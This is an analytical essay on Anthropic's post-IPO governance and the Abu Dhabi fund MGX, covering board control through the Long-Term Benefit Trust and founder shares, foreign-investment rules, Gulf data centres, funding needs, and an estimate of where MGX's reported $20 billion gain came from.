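At most companies the shareholders elect the whole board, but at Anthropic a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the majority. The trust has had the right to pick four of the seven directors since February 2026, the month of the Series G, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors, so no investor can appoint one. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the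 Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

A general shareholder vote fills the other three seats, and Anthropic's founders control that vote. Just before the listing, Anthropic issued a single "Class F" share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the general vote. Holders of Class A stock, which the public can buy, share the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quoted Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares have no vote on general matters.

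MGX has not published how many shares it owns, but it has said that its stake had gained about $20 billion at a share price of $97.17. A gain of that size requires at least 206 million shares, even if MGX paid nothing for them. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares (the $1.5 trillion listing value divided by the $83 offer price), so MGX owns at least 1.1% of the company. If it paid $5 billion in total, it owns about 1.4%. A 1.4% stake is roughly as many shares as each co-founder has, but it carries only about 1% of the general vote if all of MGX's shares are Class A.

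Outside shareholders would have more influence in two situations. If the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would double MGX's weight to about 2%. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Even then, the trust would choose most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thought the founders and employees together could overrule it until then.

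MGX therefore can't outvote anyone who matters, but the terms on which suppliers finance a company can put more pressure on it than a few percent of its votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the 33 documents filed with the S-1 that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, a chip company, is lending Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover rent on chips, at 9% interest, or 13% on notes issued during a breach of the agreement.

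No comparable contract with MGX has come to light, and neither has a board seat, an observer seat (the right to attend board meetings without voting) or a special right to information. The large financing agreements Rijo listed are with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. MGX's absence from that list is good evidence that it had no major financing or computing contract with Anthropic, since a company must file contracts that are material to its business. It is weaker evidence about smaller privileges, which a company might grant in a private side letter.

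The most useful document on this point is probably the investors' rights agreement, which Anthropic filed with the S-1. Such agreements usually entitle larger investors to regular financial reports and a chance to invest in later rounds, and most of those rights end when the company lists. Access to information would matter more for MGX than for most investors, because it also owns shares in OpenAI and in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Varghese reported that in October 2026 MGX's directors discussed strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. That doesn't show they had confidential figures, because both companies' growth was widely known.

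American law gives MGX a reason to avoid such privileges. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel, can block foreign investments or attach conditions to them. It can review even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor also gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. A small stake without these rights generally falls outside its powers. A passive investment would have been simpler for both sides, so the deal is somewhat more likely to have been passive. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't infer much from the lack of an announcement.

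### Data centres in the Gulf

Amodei's memo said Anthropic would take Gulf money but not build data centres in the Gulf, a limit that is easier to check. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic has kept to it. The company discussed computing capacity with Gulf officials in October 2025, but no agreement for a Gulf data centre has become public since.

MGX's influence may become harder to distinguish from Anthropic's need for computing capacity. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cited a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to attract the computing that American companies struggle to build at home. If Anthropic eventually rents capacity in Abu Dhabi, critics will suspect MGX's influence, but a shortage of power and building sites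 in America would explain the decision just as well. Choosing Abu Dhabi over a cheaper or safer site would be better evidence of influence.

A state investor from outside the Gulf is already involved in Anthropic's infrastructure. GIC, the Singaporean fund that led the Series G, is financing new American data centres for Anthropic with the investment firm Macquarie, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. Anthropic will pay rent, and because the data centres are in the United States, Singapore's government could not seize the chips. But Anthropic now depends on GIC for more than share capital. MGX could do something similar through Aligned Data Centers, the American operator it bought with partners. Such a deal would respect the memo's rule about location but end the "purely financial" relationship.

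MGX already has a small, indirect share of the profit on Anthropic's computing spending, but no obvious way to direct that spending. SpaceX is one of the companies that rent computing capacity to Anthropic, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and MGX is a SpaceX shareholder.

### Did Anthropic need the money?

By the end of 2026 Anthropic had raised far more money than MGX could have contributed in February. The Series H in May raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The listing in November raised about $81 billion from the public and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. An investment of $900 million, the top of the range reported for MGX, would be 3% of the Series G, 1.4% of the Series H and less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in November.

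Anthropic had also spent little of what it raised. Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, before the listing brought in more. Without the Series G, and with everything else unchanged, it would still have had about $100 billion.

Everything else might not have stayed the same, though. Cash can be useful without being spent, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a customer that can clearly pay. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The $131 billion covers that first year almost twice over, but only about a seventh of the total. Anthropic will have to pay for most of the rest from revenue or by raising more money.

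It is also unclear how much Gulf states contributed altogether. MGX invested again in the Series H and the public offering, and QIA took part in three rounds, but neither has published amounts. If Gulf investors supplied a tenth of both the Series G and the Series H, or $9.5 billion, Anthropic would still have had more than $120 billion without them. Gulf money would have been essential by late 2026 only if the Gulf funds had contributed many times more than anything reported, or if other investors had joined only because those funds did, and there is no sign of either.

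Amodei knew none of this in July 2025. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion in its latest round. According to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, OpenAI already had MGX's backing for its $500 billion data centre project and had announced plans for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Someone comparing those figures could reasonably fear that Anthropic would fall behind. Demand for its products surprised Anthropic even in 2026, according to The Information, so Amodei could hardly have counted on it a year earlier.

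There were some signs of strong demand for Anthropic's shares even then. Five days after the memo, the press reported funding talks that valued the company at about $150 billion, more than double its valuation in March. Amodei probably knew of the talks when he wrote the memo. But MGX was one of the investors involved, so the talks don't show how much Anthropic could have raised without Gulf money.

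Amodei was right about the scale of the money. He thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to offer, and Anthropic later raised more than that in total. He seems to have been too pessimistic about finding it elsewhere, although he wrote only that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without the Gulf. By February 2026 the case for needing Gulf money was much weaker, because Anthropic had sought $10 billion and raised $30 billion. It could very probably have replaced a few hundred million dollars from MGX. Figures on how many investors Anthropic turned away or cut back in that round would nearly settle the question, but companies rarely publish them.

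If Anthropic could easily have replaced MGX's money, the investment gave MGX little leverage. This is a problem for critics who argue both that Anthropic could have done without Gulf money and that it will struggle to refuse Gulf requests. Both claims can still be true if Anthropic's managers overestimated how much they needed MGX, since they would then make concessions to keep an investor they could have replaced. Amodei has the opposite problem, because the more Anthropic needed the money, the more seriously it had to take his own warning about soft power. Since its listing, Anthropic can also sell shares on the open market, which should make any one fund less important to it.

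### Who gained?

MGX's spokesperson told Bloomberg that its stake showed an unrealised gain (profit on shares not yet sold) of about $20 billion at the close on 19 November. This would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners, according to 界面's Chinese-language report *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, venture capital firms that backed Anthropic well before February 2026, had stakes worth about $25 billion each, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026). Coatue, which led the Series G, held a stake worth $10.5 billion just before the listing, according to Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake* (2026).

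MGX can't have made $20 billion from "hundreds of millions of dollars" invested in the Series G. Series H investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before their own money, about 2.4 times the $380 billion of February. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, including about $125 billion of stock newly sold in November. The older shares were therefore worth about $1.63 trillion, or 1.7 times the Series H valuation. Together, the two increases would have roughly quadrupled a February investment, so $900 million would have grown to at most $3.6 billion, a gain of $2.7 billion.

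The table shows how much MGX would have had to invest at each opportunity to make the whole $20 billion from that investment alone. The first row covers the shares that ATIC, the Mubadala company, bought from FTX's bankruptcy estate.

| Purchase | Growth in value by 19 November 2026 | Payment needed to gain $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's shares, March 2024 | about 32 times | $0.6 billion |
| Series G, February 2026 | at most 4 times | $6.7 billion, over a fifth of the round |
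| Series H, May 2026 | at most 1.7 times | $29 billion, nearly half of the round |
| Public offering, November 2026 | 1.17 times | $117 billion, more than the whole offering |

A combination of the last three doesn't explain the gain well either. If MGX had paid $900 million in the Series G, $5 billion in the Series H and another $5 billion in the public offering, it would have gained about $7 billion. Most of the gain must have come from shares it bought earlier and more cheaply. Varghese confirmed that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the Series G, but did not say when MGX bought it or from whom.

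The FTX shares are about the right size to fill the gap. DAMAC, a Dubai property group, bought 1.67 million shares in the same sale for $50 million. Forbes valued its chairman's whole Anthropic holding at $1.9 billion and attributed nearly three-quarters of that to the FTX purchase, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. That puts DAMAC's FTX shares at about $1.4 billion. ATIC bought ten times as many, so its shares would be worth about $14 billion if it kept them all.

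Counting shares gives a slightly higher figure. Anthropic had nearly 1.5 billion shares after the Series G and about 18 billion after the listing. That increase is too large to come from new investors alone, so the company probably split each share into ten. ATIC's 16.7 million FTX shares would then have become 167 million, worth $16.2 billion on 19 November. Subtracting the purchase price of nearly $500 million leaves about $15.7 billion, which would be between two-thirds and four-fifths of MGX's reported gain.

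The claim that MGX's stake includes these shares is still an inference. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) noted that Mubadala wholly owns ATIC, but Mubadala reportedly planned to keep its existing investments when it helped found MGX, and no public document records a transfer. MGX's spokesperson attributed the firm's attractive average price to investing across several funding rounds, which would not include a bankruptcy sale.

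MGX might instead have bought stock from employees or early investors, or joined an earlier round without being named. The Series F is an unlikely source, because MGX would have needed to invest more than $2 billion of the $13 billion raised to gain the missing $13 billion, and Anthropic is unlikely to have left such a large investor off its list. The FTX shares seem the most likely explanation. Mubadala's next quarterly report of its US shareholdings, due in February 2027, may help. If it lists about 167 million Anthropic shares, MGX's gain came from something other than the FTX shares.

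If the inference is right, Abu Dhabi made most of its profit from a purchase sixteen months before the memo, and the Amodeis did not object to that purchase. Turning MGX away from the Series G would have denied it at most $2.7 billion of the $20 billion, assuming it paid no more than $900 million.

The profit may not all belong to Abu Dhabi's government. Outside investors supplied part of the $49 billion in MGX's first fund and would share in the gain on any Anthropic stock the fund owns, but MGX has not said which of its accounts holds the shares. The gain is also only on paper, and it shrank by at least $1.7 billion when Anthropic's shares fell to $88.91 the day after MGX's figure was calculated. The remaining gain is still more than a third the size of MGX's first fund.
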